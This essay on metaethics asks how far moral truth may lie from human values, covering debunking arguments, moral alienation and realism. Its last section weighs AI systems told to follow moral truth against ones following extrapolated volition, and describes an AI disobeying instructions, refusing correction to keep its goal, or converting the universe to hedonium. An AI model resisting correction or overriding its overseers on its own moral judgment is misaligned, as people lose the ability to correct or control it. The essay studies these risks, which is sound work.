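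Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best, and *fussy* if it counts very few. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time who are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with nature restored and hardly any animals suffering. Most of us would be delighted with this, but it would fall far short of the best future if the moral truth is that value grows in proportion to the resources that go into good lives. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, though its people might be wrong only about the importance of size.

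Even if the moral truth puts an upper limit on value, a small proportion of bad things may still leave a future far short of that limit. Suppose there are equal limits on how much all the good things and all the bad things in the universe can count, and one star system's worth of either gets halfway to its limit. A civilisation spread over ten billion trillion stars would come very close to the limit for good. But if one of those star systems were full of suffering, the bad would subtract half of the maximum, and the future would score at most 0.5 out of 1.

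Moorhouse and MacAskill argue carefully that most plausible moral views are fussy, but they set aside the easygoing exceptions partly because those views have consequences that seem wrong to them. Although this is a normal way to do moral philosophy, debunkers can't rely on the conclusion, because they don't trust moral intuitions. They can't assume that moral truth is fussy, just as they can't assume that it resembles human values.

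### Forethought's claim that realism makes moral truth distant

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view is likely much more "distant" from what people now prefer, and would probably strike most people as "very weird and even alien". Few if any answers to the question of expected distance are more direct.

The essay offers very little argument for the claim about distance. Distance here means how far the demands of morality depart from what people would be inclined to do anyway. The essay then turns to whether people would be motivated to follow a moral view that is distant in this sense. The claim has no footnote in the extensively footnoted collected edition, MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*.

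Part of the claim, that the expected distance is greater on realism than on subjectivism, needs hardly any support. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it, so the gap between your preferences and the truth is zero by definition. On realism there is at least some chance of a gap, so the expected distance must be greater than zero. But this would be true even if the expected distance were tiny, so it doesn't show that moral truth would be alien.

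The argument that a near-best future is a narrow target does not show that moral truth is far from human values, because a narrow target can be familiar. If the truth is that everyone's happiness matters equally and we should create as much of it as possible, humanity could easily lose almost all the available value, even though that theory is easy to explain and has been familiar since Bentham.

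Another possible argument starts from widespread moral error. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the present world is a moral catastrophe from many points of view. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals point to tens of billions living in misery on farms. Whoever is right, a great many people are wrong about a very important moral question. This is good evidence that most people are some distance from moral truth, especially if we measure distance by lost value. But concern for embryos and concern for hens are both recognisably human, so widespread error is weak evidence that the truth would seem alien to everybody.

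The strongest argument would combine debunking with a prior that spreads probability widely over possible moral truths. Most of those truths would be alien, because there are many more ways to differ from human values than to resemble them. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't make this argument, which is only as strong as its prior.

They also use "realism" in a broader sense than robust realism. MacAskill defines it as the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone thinks. This includes views on which moral facts have effects. The two authors take seriously the possibility that goodness is a property of some experiences, and that having such an experience makes a person more likely to believe that it is good. If so, people could learn something about value from their own lives, and we should expect them to be closer to the truth. Robust realists can't say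 this, because they hold that goodness never causes beliefs. The claim about distance is therefore more plausible for robust realism than for realism in general.

MacAskill once thought that humanity, if it survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of the value it could, and he now estimates 5% to 10%. We can't treat the missing 90% or more as the distance between human values and moral truth, because it also includes value lost in futures where people know what is best but don't care, or care but fail to bring it about.

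### How the argument also counts against realism

Debunking arguments bear on how far human values are from moral truth only if there is an independent moral truth. Kahane points out that people who use these arguments often overlook this assumption. Street does not, since she treats massive error as a reason to reject realism. So her argument raises the probability that human values are far from moral truth if robust realism is true, but lowers the probability of robust realism itself.

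An example with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that robust realism is true. She thinks there is a 10% chance that people are massively wrong if it is true and a 5% chance if it isn't (people can misjudge even what their own values imply). Overall, she thinks there is a 6.5% chance that people are massively wrong, including a 3% chance that they are wrong because there is a distant moral truth of the robust realist's kind.

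She then reads Street and decides that massive error would be 80% likely if robust realism were true. If she changes nothing else, the chance of a distant moral truth rises from 3% to 24%, and the overall chance that people are massively wrong rises to 27.5%.

She may find that second figure impossible to believe. Suppose she is so sure of ordinary morality that she won't put the chance of massive error above 10%. She can reach that limit by scaling down the probability of every possibility in which people are massively wrong by the same proportion, and scaling up the others. Her probability for robust realism then falls from 30% to about 16%. The chance of massive error given robust realism also falls, from 80% to about 54%, because her confidence in ordinary morality is evidence against a distant truth as well as against realism. The chance that there is a distant moral truth is then about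 9%, well below 24% but still about three times what it was before she read Street.

How far she may adjust her probabilities depends on whether her confidence in ordinary morality is good evidence. If antirealism is true, it probably is, since moral truth then depends on attitudes like hers. If robust realism is true, the debunking argument implies that she would have been just as confident had she been completely wrong. She has to decide how much weight to give her confidence before she knows which view is correct. If she gives it a lot of weight, she will end up agreeing with Street or accepting a realism on which human values are roughly right. If she gives it none, she loses Street's main reason for rejecting realism and has to take seriously the possibility that there is a moral truth nothing like what anyone wants.

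## When a distant moral truth would alienate people

If moral truth is nothing like what anyone wants, people who discovered it might still come to love it, or they might understand it perfectly and feel nothing.

A person is alienated from what is right if she knows what it is, fully understands it and the consequences of her actions, and still finds no appeal in it. Her alienation is permanent if nothing she could learn would change this.

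Most reluctance to do the right thing isn't alienation from it. The thirsty woman at the poisoned well just doesn't know the water is poisoned. A smoker who lights up after promising to stop is weak-willed, since she can see what is good about healthy lungs. A man who spends two years nursing his dying father may hate nearly every day of it, but he knows why it is worth doing. Even the mother who agrees that she ought to leave her daughter in the fire and save five children she doesn't know isn't alienated from what is right, because she can see what would be good about their surviving.

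An alienated person may also want to do what is right simply because it is right. Forethought explains that philosophers distinguish between wanting to do good *de dicto* and *de re*. Someone who wants to do good *de dicto* wants to do whatever is best, and would change course if she learned she had been wrong about what is best. Someone who wants to do good *de re* wants some particular thing that happens to be good, such as helping the poor. An alienated person can want to do what is right only *de dicto*.

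Samuel (2023) uses "alienation" more broadly in *Alienation and the Metaphysics of Normativity*. He calls people normatively alienated if facts about what they ought to do are irrelevant or obscure to them, like the number of stars in a distant galaxy. The facts may fail to motivate them, they may not accept the facts' authority, or they may be unable to find out what the facts are. Debunking arguments concern the last of these problems, but alienation in the narrower sense is about motivation, so people could still suffer from it after solving the whole problem of moral knowledge.

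Philosophers of well-being have debated a similar question about how little something can engage a person and still be good for him. The question arises because many of them accept Railton's remark that we would have an "intolerably alienated" idea of someone's good if it could fail to engage him at all, even when he was rational and informed. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo argues that a person can be engaged by something without valuing it. Someone might spend her life happily eating, dancing and reading without valuing enjoyment, and the enjoyment would still plausibly be good for her. But it would be absurd to tell a woman that her tedious job, manipulative family and shaming religion were good for her if nothing connected with them gave her any positive feeling.

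Railton's remark concerns only what is good *for* someone, so it doesn't rule out alienation from moral truth. But if he is right, something that appeals to no one can't be good for anyone. A world devoted to it might be the best possible world without being good for anyone who lives there.

### Making helium

Suppose the most important moral goal is for there to be as much helium as possible. Philosophers prove this, and everyone checks the proof without finding a mistake. People also know all there is to know about helium. Yet they go on playing games, falling in love and bringing up children. When aliens who appreciate helium ask these people how they can waste so many chances to make more of it, the people can only answer that they don't care. The aliens would see them much as we see a psychopath.

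Some people might make helium because they felt it was their duty. They could look for things to like about it, try to raise their children to like it and, if all that failed, ask surgeons to alter their brains.

The example assumes that these people haven't missed anything, so it would be a mistake to imagine them saying that helium is apparently what matters but that they can't see why. On many realist views, explanations in ethics eventually stop at facts that have no further explanation. If the goodness of helium is one of these facts, people who know that helium is good have nothing more to understand.

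Still, it is hard to imagine a proof that helium is the highest good that wouldn't also make helium more attractive to us. Our imaginations may be too weak, or the case may make no sense because fully understanding that something is good includes being drawn to it. Whether anyone could be alienated from moral truth therefore depends on what moral understanding is.

### Three views of moral understanding

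According to externalist realism, moral truth doesn't depend on what people care about, and someone can understand it completely without being moved by it. Knowing what is right is then a bit like knowing which baseball player has the best batting average, which some people find thrilling and others don't.

Under internalist realism, moral truth is also independent of what people care about, but anyone who fully understood it would come to care about it. If helium were the highest good, the aliens could eventually get us to see what is good about it without brainwashing us.

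According to internalist antirealism, what a person should do depends on her own attitudes, in particular what she would care about if she fully and vividly understood the world. The table applies the three views to a machine that cares only about making paperclips, a stock example in discussions of AI.

| View | Does what is right depend on one's own values? | Does full understanding always make one care about it? | What should the machine do? | What would it want after ideal reflection? |
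|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist realism | No | No | Whatever is truly right | Paperclips |
| Internalist realism | No | Yes | Whatever is truly right | Whatever is truly right |
| Internalist antirealism | Yes | Yes | Make paperclips | Paperclips |

Only externalist realism allows permanent alienation. On internalist realism, people who feel nothing for what is right have not yet fully understood it. On internalist antirealism, if a person would still feel nothing for an action after understanding everything, it is not what she should do.

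In a thought experiment, a woman wakes up in hell, where demons tell her that her imprisonment is just and that she must not try to escape. She can't see what she did to deserve it. If either internalist view is true, she can at least be sure that she ought to submit only if she would agree once she understood. If externalist realism is true, perhaps she ought to stay but would never see why, however wise she became.

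Internalist realists think that moral facts, once understood, could replace everything a person cares about, whatever her starting values. This view probably comes closest to what most people hope for from a moral truth. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) points out that realists have usually wanted more than true moral claims, and quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's name for what they want in addition, "conclusive to-be-doneness". But nobody has a good account of how it would work. Facts seem to move people only by connecting with something they already care about, as news of a train delay matters to someone who has a train to catch.

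Robust realists face an additional difficulty because they hold that moral facts cause nothing. It would have to be people's *beliefs* about those facts that changed their desires. A false belief would presumably work just as well, so one of Darwin's hive-bees could feel irresistibly drawn to killing her brothers because she wrongly believed that she ought to. An internalist might answer that only real understanding has this power, but she would then have to explain what understanding adds to a true belief without appealing to any effect of the moral facts on people. Robust realism doesn't imply externalism, but it is much easier to combine with externalism than with internalism.

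### Learning the truth and not caring

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in an essay for Forethought that people might fail to act on moral truth on either form of realism. If externalism is correct, a whole society could agree about what is right and have no inclination to do it. If internalism is correct, learning the truth would motivate people to act on it, so anyone who suspected that it would turn her against her own interests might prefer not to learn it. They suggest that something like this already happens with charity, where some people believe they ought to give more but don't, and others dislike hearing that they should.

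Internalism here means only that someone who believes an act is wrong will be at least somewhat more averse to it. This is weaker than internalist realism, which holds that full understanding would bring all of a person's concerns into line with moral truth. Someone faintly attracted to helium and far more attached to her children would fit the weaker view, but she would probably still choose to spend her time with her children.

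They also ask the reader to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special importance, and would want to spend the money differently. They ask whether this suspicion would change how you spend it now. They suspect that many people would find their ideally reflective selves undesirably alien and ignore their advice.

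None of these examples involves alienation in the strict sense. People who don't give to charity can usually see what would be good about a child not dying of malaria. The person buying the present would, by stipulation, find her new view motivating if she ever reached it. But if people often fail to act on duties whose point they can see, they are unlikely to work harder for one whose point they can't see. Internalism would also give less protection than it seems to, because even if nobody could be permanently alienated by a truth they fully understood, people could still refuse to understand it.

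There is some evidence on the other side. *The Moral Void* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a 1966 experiment in which the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren, aged 8 to 14, the biblical story of Joshua's army killing everyone in Jericho. Of these children, 66% approved of what Joshua did and 26% totally disapproved. Another 168 children read the same story about a General Lin in ancient China, and only 7% approved, while 75% totally disapproved. Yudkowsky thinks the mention of God turned off the children's moral judgement and that the word "morality" might do the same to adults.

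The children may just have sided with their own people, and it is much easier to approve of a massacre from a classroom than to take part in one. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that people would reject an alien morality if they believed it had the right authority behind it.

### Distance without alienation, and the reverse

A moral truth could be extremely far from human values without alienating anyone who understood it. Suppose the best thing in the universe is a kind of experience that no unaltered human brain can have. We produce none of it and don't try to, so measured by lost value, we could hardly be further from the truth. But people who altered their brains to have the experience might find it more wonderful than anything they had known, and be grateful to whoever suggested it.

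Suppose instead that ordinary opinion is right about cruelty, honesty, generosity and nearly everything else, but that loving one person more than another is wrong, even if nobody is neglected as a result. This moral truth is very close to human values if distance is measured by the number of questions people get wrong. Yet a husband could understand it completely and still see no reason to love his wife less. Universal benevolence is easier to accept, because a parent who sacrifices her child's interests to help strangers can at least see what they gain, whereas nobody would benefit if the husband gave up his love.

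So even a good estimate of the expected distance between human values and moral truth would not tell us how alienated people would be.

In *Immoral realism*, Hayward (2019) argues that it is wrong even to let a commitment like the husband's depend on facts of this kind. A man who would stop caring about his partner if she gained weight is a bad partner, even if he treats her perfectly well while she is thin. Hayward thinks robust realists are in a similar position. They are committed to saying that if there were no irreducible moral facts, his partner would not matter, even if her pain, her feelings for him and their life together were exactly the same.

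Realists can reply that accepting a conditional doesn't oblige anyone to draw its conclusion when its condition turns out to be true. Most people believe that a creature without a brain has no thoughts. But if doctors scanned a woman's head and found it empty, she should conclude that some creatures can think without a brain, not that she has no thoughts. Similarly, a realist who discovered that there were no irreducible moral facts could give up her theory of morality and go on caring about her partner.

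This seems a good answer to Hayward, but it doesn't help the husband. He has discovered an independent moral truth that condemns his love, so if he keeps loving his wife and rejects the proof, he is making a mistake. Hayward's argument can't show that such a truth is impossible, since it rests on a moral judgement that would be false if the truth existed. But it helps explain why many decent people would refuse to act on the truth, and why the rest of us would see their refusal as loyalty.

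### If there is no independent moral truth

Antirealism keeps what is right close to what each person would value on reflection, but different people may come to value different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both end up as classical utilitarians, already a remarkable amount of agreement. They would still need to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that no one has ever had. If nothing about the experiences themselves settles how good they are, the two are unlikely to pick the same ones. People may also differ in how they reflect, such as in whether they would give up a strong intuition for the sake of a simpler theory. Anyone who replies that there is one objectively correct way to reflect has lost much of the motive for being an antirealist.

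Forethought compares people who agree now to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers must still be close together, but that is no reason to think they will be close after a hundred miles. Suppose each person's views move one unit in a random direction at every stage of reflection. Two people who started together will typically be about 14 units apart after 100 stages, and about 141 after 10,000.

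People would stay closer together if something kept pulling them back towards where they started. If each person also drifted a tenth of the way back before every step, they would typically stay about three units apart, however many steps they took. Our shared dislike of pain and love of our children might have this effect. That pull might not last if people could redesign their own minds and remove its source.

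If people's values do diverge, antirealism rules out only a person's permanent alienation from what is right by the standard of her own values. She can still be alienated from what is right by other people's standards. If those people decide what the world is like, she could spend her life surrounded by things she can't care about, even though there is no independent moral truth.

### Treating one's own indifference as a fault

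A realist might say that if people really do have most reason to make helium, their indifference to it is a defect, and they should try to repair that defect rather than complain about helium.

Chappell, in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, offers some support for this. He responds to Christine Korsgaard's objection that it would be strange to organise one's life around an irreducible property called goodness. Chappell agrees, but thinks realists don't recommend doing so. The property *marks* certain ordinary things, such as happiness and other people, as worth caring about, and the right response is to care about those things. A man who visits his sick brother only because visiting him is right has missed what is valuable about his brother. Chappell adds that someone who is not moved at all by what she judges to be good is failing by her own standards, which is unsurprising because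 people are far from perfectly rational.

If helium is good, then people who make it out of a sense of duty are also getting something wrong. They should care about helium itself, and if they can't, they have a reason to change.

They may feel that they have lost nothing, since they never cared about helium. But Railton (1984) points out that a person can suffer a loss by being alienated from something she was never close to, just as it is a loss never to have had an education or appreciated music. He also denies that alienation is always bad on balance.

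Yudkowsky would object at an earlier step. In *The Moral Void*, he imagines finding a stone tablet, built into the structure of the universe, inscribed "Pain Is Good". He asks why anyone should listen to it, and suggests that people work out what they would have *liked* it to say and do that. One reader replies in a comment that he would call his own intuition wrong and try to follow the tablet, because that is what "morality" means. He adds that he can't write his own tablet, since a psychopath could do the same.

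If the tablet really states what people ought to do, the reader is right, because whether one should do what one should do is hardly a question. But that answer may not move anyone who isn't already moved, for one of two reasons that Samuel groups together. A person may accept the authority of moral truth and still feel unmoved by it, in which case she can regard her indifference as a fault. If she doesn't accept its authority, she will see nothing to correct, and the realist can tell her that she is mistaken but can't make her care.

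A woman with severe depression may know that her son is delightful and feel nothing when he comes into the room. She is right to treat this as an illness, because she wants to enjoy his company again. If the woman who is indifferent to helium has an operation to make her love it, she may wake up delighted with helium and bored by her son. By hypothesis her new values are correct, so she is no longer alienated from what is right. But before the operation, she wanted to become this person only because she wanted to do whatever was right.

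## What an AI told to follow moral truth would do

Before she cared about helium, the woman who had the operation wanted to do whatever was right. An AI told to follow moral truth would start with the same motive, but it would have no son or earlier life to give up.

### Bostrom's proposal

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the main reason for building such an AI. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than the best human minds at almost everything. If ethical questions have correct answers reachable by reasoning and weighing evidence, it should answer them more accurately than people can. Its designers would still have to choose its goals, since Bostrom sees nothing to stop a superintelligence from caring only about paperclips.

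In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called his version of the goal of following moral truth "moral rightness". If the AI found no suitable moral truths, it could follow humanity's extrapolated volition instead, or shut itself down. In *Superintelligence 24*, a summary for a reading group, Katja Grace (2015) notes that moral rightness avoids some complications of extrapolated volition. She adds that if moral realism is true, moral rightness is the better of the two, though it may be terrible for us.

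One objection is that "do what is right" is not yet an instruction an AI can carry out. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines ancient Greeks who build a powerful AI and realise that they may be wrong about some things. They can't just tell it to compute what is right, because they have to give it a question it can compute. Bostrom answers that an AI with a good grasp of language could work out what people mean by "morally right". That may be so, but someone can understand the phrase "the oldest living tree" without knowing which tree it is. She could at least find out by counting rings, but the AI may have no comparable way to find out what is right.

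Bostrom also saw that the proposal could turn out very badly for humans. Suppose an act is right only if no other act available to the AI would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are inefficient at producing pleasure, so we would probably all die.

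Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to humans and other animals and converts the other hundred billion galaxies. He thought someone could prefer this and still place great weight on morality. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to judging it. Perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> beings would flourish there under the compromise, but 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones could have existed in their place. Häggström's argument is that pointing to the other galaxies no more justifies this loss than seven billion survivors would excuse a murder.

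If that theory of morality is true, Häggström is right, and the compromise is enormously wrong. He admits he would also like to keep the Milky Way. Designers who built in the compromise would be giving up part of the realist target because they disliked its consequences.

In an even bleaker possibility that Häggström describes, the AI might discover that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that evolution has led people to overestimate how happy they are. The best attainable world would then contain no sentient beings, and the AI would set about killing them all. This argument debunks people's beliefs about their own happiness, which is a psychological fact, so an AI that already accepted hedonism could reach the conclusion by studying brains.

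### What an AI would have to go on

Today's language models learn to predict human writing, and further training makes them more likely to give answers that people rate highly. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes both stages as ways for an AI to acquire human moral values. The AI picks up moral patterns from the text, and the ratings reward cooperative answers and penalise antisocial ones.

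If moral truths cause nothing, they had no effect on what people wrote, which answers the raters liked, or any number inside the model. The AI is then no better placed than the robot with the unopened envelope. Ratings shape the AI's judgements roughly as reproductive success shaped those of our ancestors. They favour judgements that the raters approve of, whether or not the judgements are true, and knowing this requires no speculation about the distant past.

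A cleverer reasoner would still avoid many human mistakes. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, points out that people change their moral verdicts when a question is reworded, look for evidence that they were right, and can't work out what many rival theories imply at once. A superintelligence might avoid all three problems. That would be valuable, since a lot of bad moral judgement rests on bad logic or wrong facts. But Darwin's hive-bees would go on killing their brothers even if wording no longer swayed them, because that improvement would not change the values they reason from.

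An AI may not do better without the human starting point. One reader of Grace's post worried that AIs without an evolutionary history like ours would lack the intuitions needed to start judging moral theories, and that a superintelligence might dismiss our intuitions as arbitrary if we built them in. The reader saw no other way forward, and it is hard to think of one, because we can't work out what is valuable from logic alone.

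The prospects are better if Parfit was right about rational insight. Sekatskaya compares moral truth with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly all get the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are real in this way, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree about them. But being better at reasoning would help an AI find moral truth only if reasoning can reveal moral truth at all.

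An AI might be able to find out which of these describes us. Lu suggests that a superintelligence could simulate minds with very different senses and ways of thinking. For example, it could simulate reflective bees, reflective lions and creatures that had always lived alone, and let each kind argue about ethics for a million years.

If the creatures all came to believe in universal benevolence, that would be far better evidence for the principle than the supposed agreement of five religious traditions. But it would matter what they agreed on. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, as Sekatskaya observes, because groups without one tend to die out. That would explain why the creatures agreed on the rule, whether or not it is true. Agreement on a principle that had never helped any of them would be much harder to explain away, provided the AI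 had not unwittingly given them all its own habits of thought, which it learned from us. If the bees and lions never agreed, Street's view of reflection would look much stronger.

### Near or far, accessible or not

An AI has epistemic access to moral truth if its moral beliefs are connected to that truth in a way that makes them evidence about it. Moral truth may be close to human values or far from them, and the AI may or may not have access to it.

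| | The AI has access | The AI has no access |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth is near** | It corrects some human mistakes, and most people can see why | It does well if it stays close to human values, but can't tell that it should |
| **Truth is far** | It does what is right, and people may find the result alien | It acts on false moral beliefs, which may be familiar or strange |

An AI can confront people with an alien moral truth only if that truth is far from human values and the AI discovers it. Suppose that helium is the highest good and that no reasoner could ever discover this. An AI trained on human writing won't make helium because of this. It might cure diseases, restore forests and leave people delighted with a world that is in fact nearly worthless. It would do the same if the highest good were oxygen.

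An AI without access to moral truth could still do something horrifying. It might keep the human belief that pleasure is good, drop the other human moral beliefs for simplicity, and start making hedonium. An accident of training might instead give it a conviction that no human has ever held. People would find the resulting world alien, but the cause would be the AI's mistake rather than moral truth.

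If moral truth is near but inaccessible, trying to improve one's values is risky. A walker who is close to home in thick fog but doesn't know which way home is will probably end up further away if she sets off at random. An AI that started close to moral truth would likewise do best to leave its values roughly as they were, but it would have no way of knowing this.

The replies to Street differ over which of these situations to expect. On a third-factor reply like Enoch's, the truth is fairly near and the AI has some access to it. An AI that learned its moral beliefs from people would start out roughly right about survival and welfare, and could improve by removing inconsistencies. However, people who value survival for enjoyment would run a hospital in much the same way as people who value it for accomplishment, but the two groups would do completely different things with a hundred billion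 galaxies. So even if this reply is correct, an AI that got one question slightly wrong might waste nearly everything.

Selective debunking makes it more likely that moral truth is both accessible and far from human values. If careful thinkers can recognise that universal benevolence is true, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe, an AI should be able to as well. In the burning building, a household robot that accepted the principle would leave its owners' daughter to save two of the neighbours' children. The robot might also find the principle easier to live by than any mother would, since any partiality it had towards the daughter would come only from human writing or its makers.

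The first option Street offers the realist is that natural selection had no relation to moral truth. In that case, people have no access to moral truth, and an AI that learned from them probably has none either. The distance between human values and moral truth then affects how much the world the AI brings about is really worth, but not what the AI does.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Take the earlier credences in the three hypotheses and add some guesses about each:

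| Hypothesis | Credence | Chance of access | Chance that truth is far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third factor | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Selective debunking | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The chance that moral truth is far from human values is 50%. If access and distance are independent within each hypothesis, the chance that it is far *and* the AI can find it is

0.4 × 0 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.084,

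or about 8%. The figure is so much lower because the hypothesis that does most to make the truth distant also puts it out of the AI's reach. These numbers take robust realism for granted. Someone who gave it a 30% chance would put the overall risk at about 2.5%, and lower still if she thought that people who fully understood the truth would come to care about it.

### Checking an AI's claims to moral knowledge

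Suppose an AI told to follow moral truth announces that helium is the highest good. From the announcement alone, people couldn't tell whether the AI had seen something they weren't intelligent enough to see or had gone wrong.

People can check a mathematical proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it. They can check the logic of a moral argument in the same way, but somebody still has to judge whether its premises are true. If the engineers reject every premise that strikes them as absurd, the AI can never teach them anything very surprising, but if they don't, they have no protection from its mistakes.

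Lu sees this as a serious difficulty for realists. If there are moral facts to discover, a superintelligence is much more likely than we are to discover them, which seems a reason to do as it says. But its goals might have nothing to do with human beings. Lu's examples are spreading intelligence, exploring the universe and stabilising the galaxy. Its reasoning might also be too abstract for anyone to follow, and Lu thinks realism offers little help to people unwilling to trust the superintelligence blindly.

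Lu also suggests that an AI's ethics becoming incomprehensible to humans would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. But it would be weak evidence, since a malfunctioning AI's ethics might be incomprehensible too.

In the example with invented numbers, the AI has no access to moral truth in 64% of cases. Suppose that in three out of ten of those cases it arrives at some alien doctrine anyway, and that an AI with access always reports the truth. If it then reports an alien doctrine, the chance that the doctrine is true is

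0.084 / (0.084 + 0.64 × 0.3) ≈ 0.30.

So even someone certain of robust realism should think the AI is probably mistaken. Before she started making helium, she would need to be much more confident that AIs seldom make this kind of mistake.

The philosophers Klincewicz and Frank, whose work Lu discusses, compare a realist AI to a "moral microscope". They warn that without a reliable way of gaining moral knowledge, it may mistake bias for moral fact. A biologist can test a new microscope on a slide she has already examined with another one, but the only other instrument for checking the AI's moral findings is the human judgements it learned from. An AI built on antirealist assumptions might preserve the same biases as attitudes, but it wouldn't present them as discoveries.

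Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives a general account of when to defer to AI. Lange argues that some AI systems should count as authorities because they have demonstrated their reliability, and that people are justified in mistrusting systems that haven't. On this account, users should weigh even a reliable system's verdict alongside their own reasons rather than let it replace them.

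An AI can build a track record in medicine because doctors see whether patients recover. It could do the same for the many moral questions that depend on ordinary facts, such as whether a policy will cause a famine. If it predicted famines correctly for fifty years, a government would be foolish to ignore its predictions. But that record would be no evidence that it knew how much a famine matters compared with a shortage of helium, because no event would reveal whether it was right about that.

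### Following extrapolated volition instead

What people would want after reflection depends on their psychology. Their psychology affects what they say, choose and regret, so an AI could gather evidence about it. The evidence would be incomplete, since nobody has finished reflecting, but the AI would at least be studying something that could influence its beliefs.

In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) asks whether an AI meant to serve human values should assume that moral facts exist, deny it, or stay open-minded. In his example, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. Both could easily have what they want. But suppose the AI has wrongly concluded that the Golden Rule is a moral fact. It reasons that Alice can't really want cake, since she wants others to go without it, and that Bob can't really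 want pie for the same reason. As a result, neither gets any dessert.

If moral facts exist, an AI that denies them might still do better than expected. Worley suggests that it could pick them up indirectly, through their influence on human values. Robust realists can't accept this explanation, because they think moral facts have no such influence. They could instead say that a third factor makes human values resemble the moral truth, so an AI that follows those values will also act roughly in line with it.

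Worley recommends the open-minded AI, which would start with human preferences and look for moral facts without assuming that it will find any. He argues that wrongly trusting a dangerous design could be catastrophic, while wrongly rejecting a good one would do comparatively little harm. This is sensible by ordinary standards, but it partly depends on a moral judgment about how much would be lost by rejecting a good design. If value in fact grows with the number of galaxies full of happy minds, rejecting the AI that would have filled them could mean losing almost everything of value.

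If moral truth is near and accessible, it makes little difference which target the designers choose. If it is inaccessible, extrapolated volition is clearly safer, because an AI aimed at moral truth would be acting on beliefs that neither the truth nor anyone's wishes had corrected. Only if the truth is far and accessible does the realist target have a large advantage, and then only by the standard of that truth. The people who lived under it might have been much happier with the other AI. (Häggström thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover moral truth and act on it unprompted. If so, the choice of target would protect nobody.)

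A reader of Grace's post thought we should choose moral rightness over extrapolated volition if we had evidence that extrapolated volition contained unacceptable suffering because "our true values suck". People might go on ignoring the misery of farmed animals, for example, however long they reflected. This real danger is one of the better reasons for wanting a standard outside human attitudes. But anyone who judged the suffering unacceptable would be using their own values, and if most people would come to share that judgement, an AI following extrapolated volition would act on it.

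People can choose extrapolated volition without betting that realism is false. Grace points out that if people care about objective morality, an AI that follows their extrapolated volition will care about it too and investigate it. If people would on reflection want to obey moral truth at any cost, the AI would try to do so. If they would want to obey it everywhere except in the Milky Way, as in Bostrom's compromise, the AI would do that, and the decision would no longer belong to a few programmers. If the AI concluded that nobody could know the moral truth, people would presumably not want it to risk the universe on a guess.

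Bostrom's fallback, which tells the AI to switch to extrapolated volition if there are no moral truths, is supposed to give the realist target some of the same protection. But it wouldn't help if moral truths exist and nobody can know them. The AI would also have to switch whenever it couldn't know the moral truths, and it wouldn't recognize that it couldn't if it mistook its own biases for insight.

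Both targets could fail in other ways. An AI might misunderstand what people would want, or people's considered wishes might conflict. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a false utopia, a future that looks desirable now but in which people have irreversibly lost something they need to flourish.

People who gave an AI this goal would also find it hard to change their minds later. Bostrom argued in the same paper that an AI with a clear top goal will generally keep it, because giving it up would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Sekatskaya adds that if realism is true and an AI discovers that its human instructions conflict with moral truth, it will be morally obliged to disobey them. We would hope for the same from a good person given a wicked order. But an AI that was wrong about helium would refuse correction for the same reason, and our objections would sway it less the more sincerely it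 wanted to do right. An AI that followed our extrapolated volition, and had understood it correctly, would stop if we would still want it to after full reflection.
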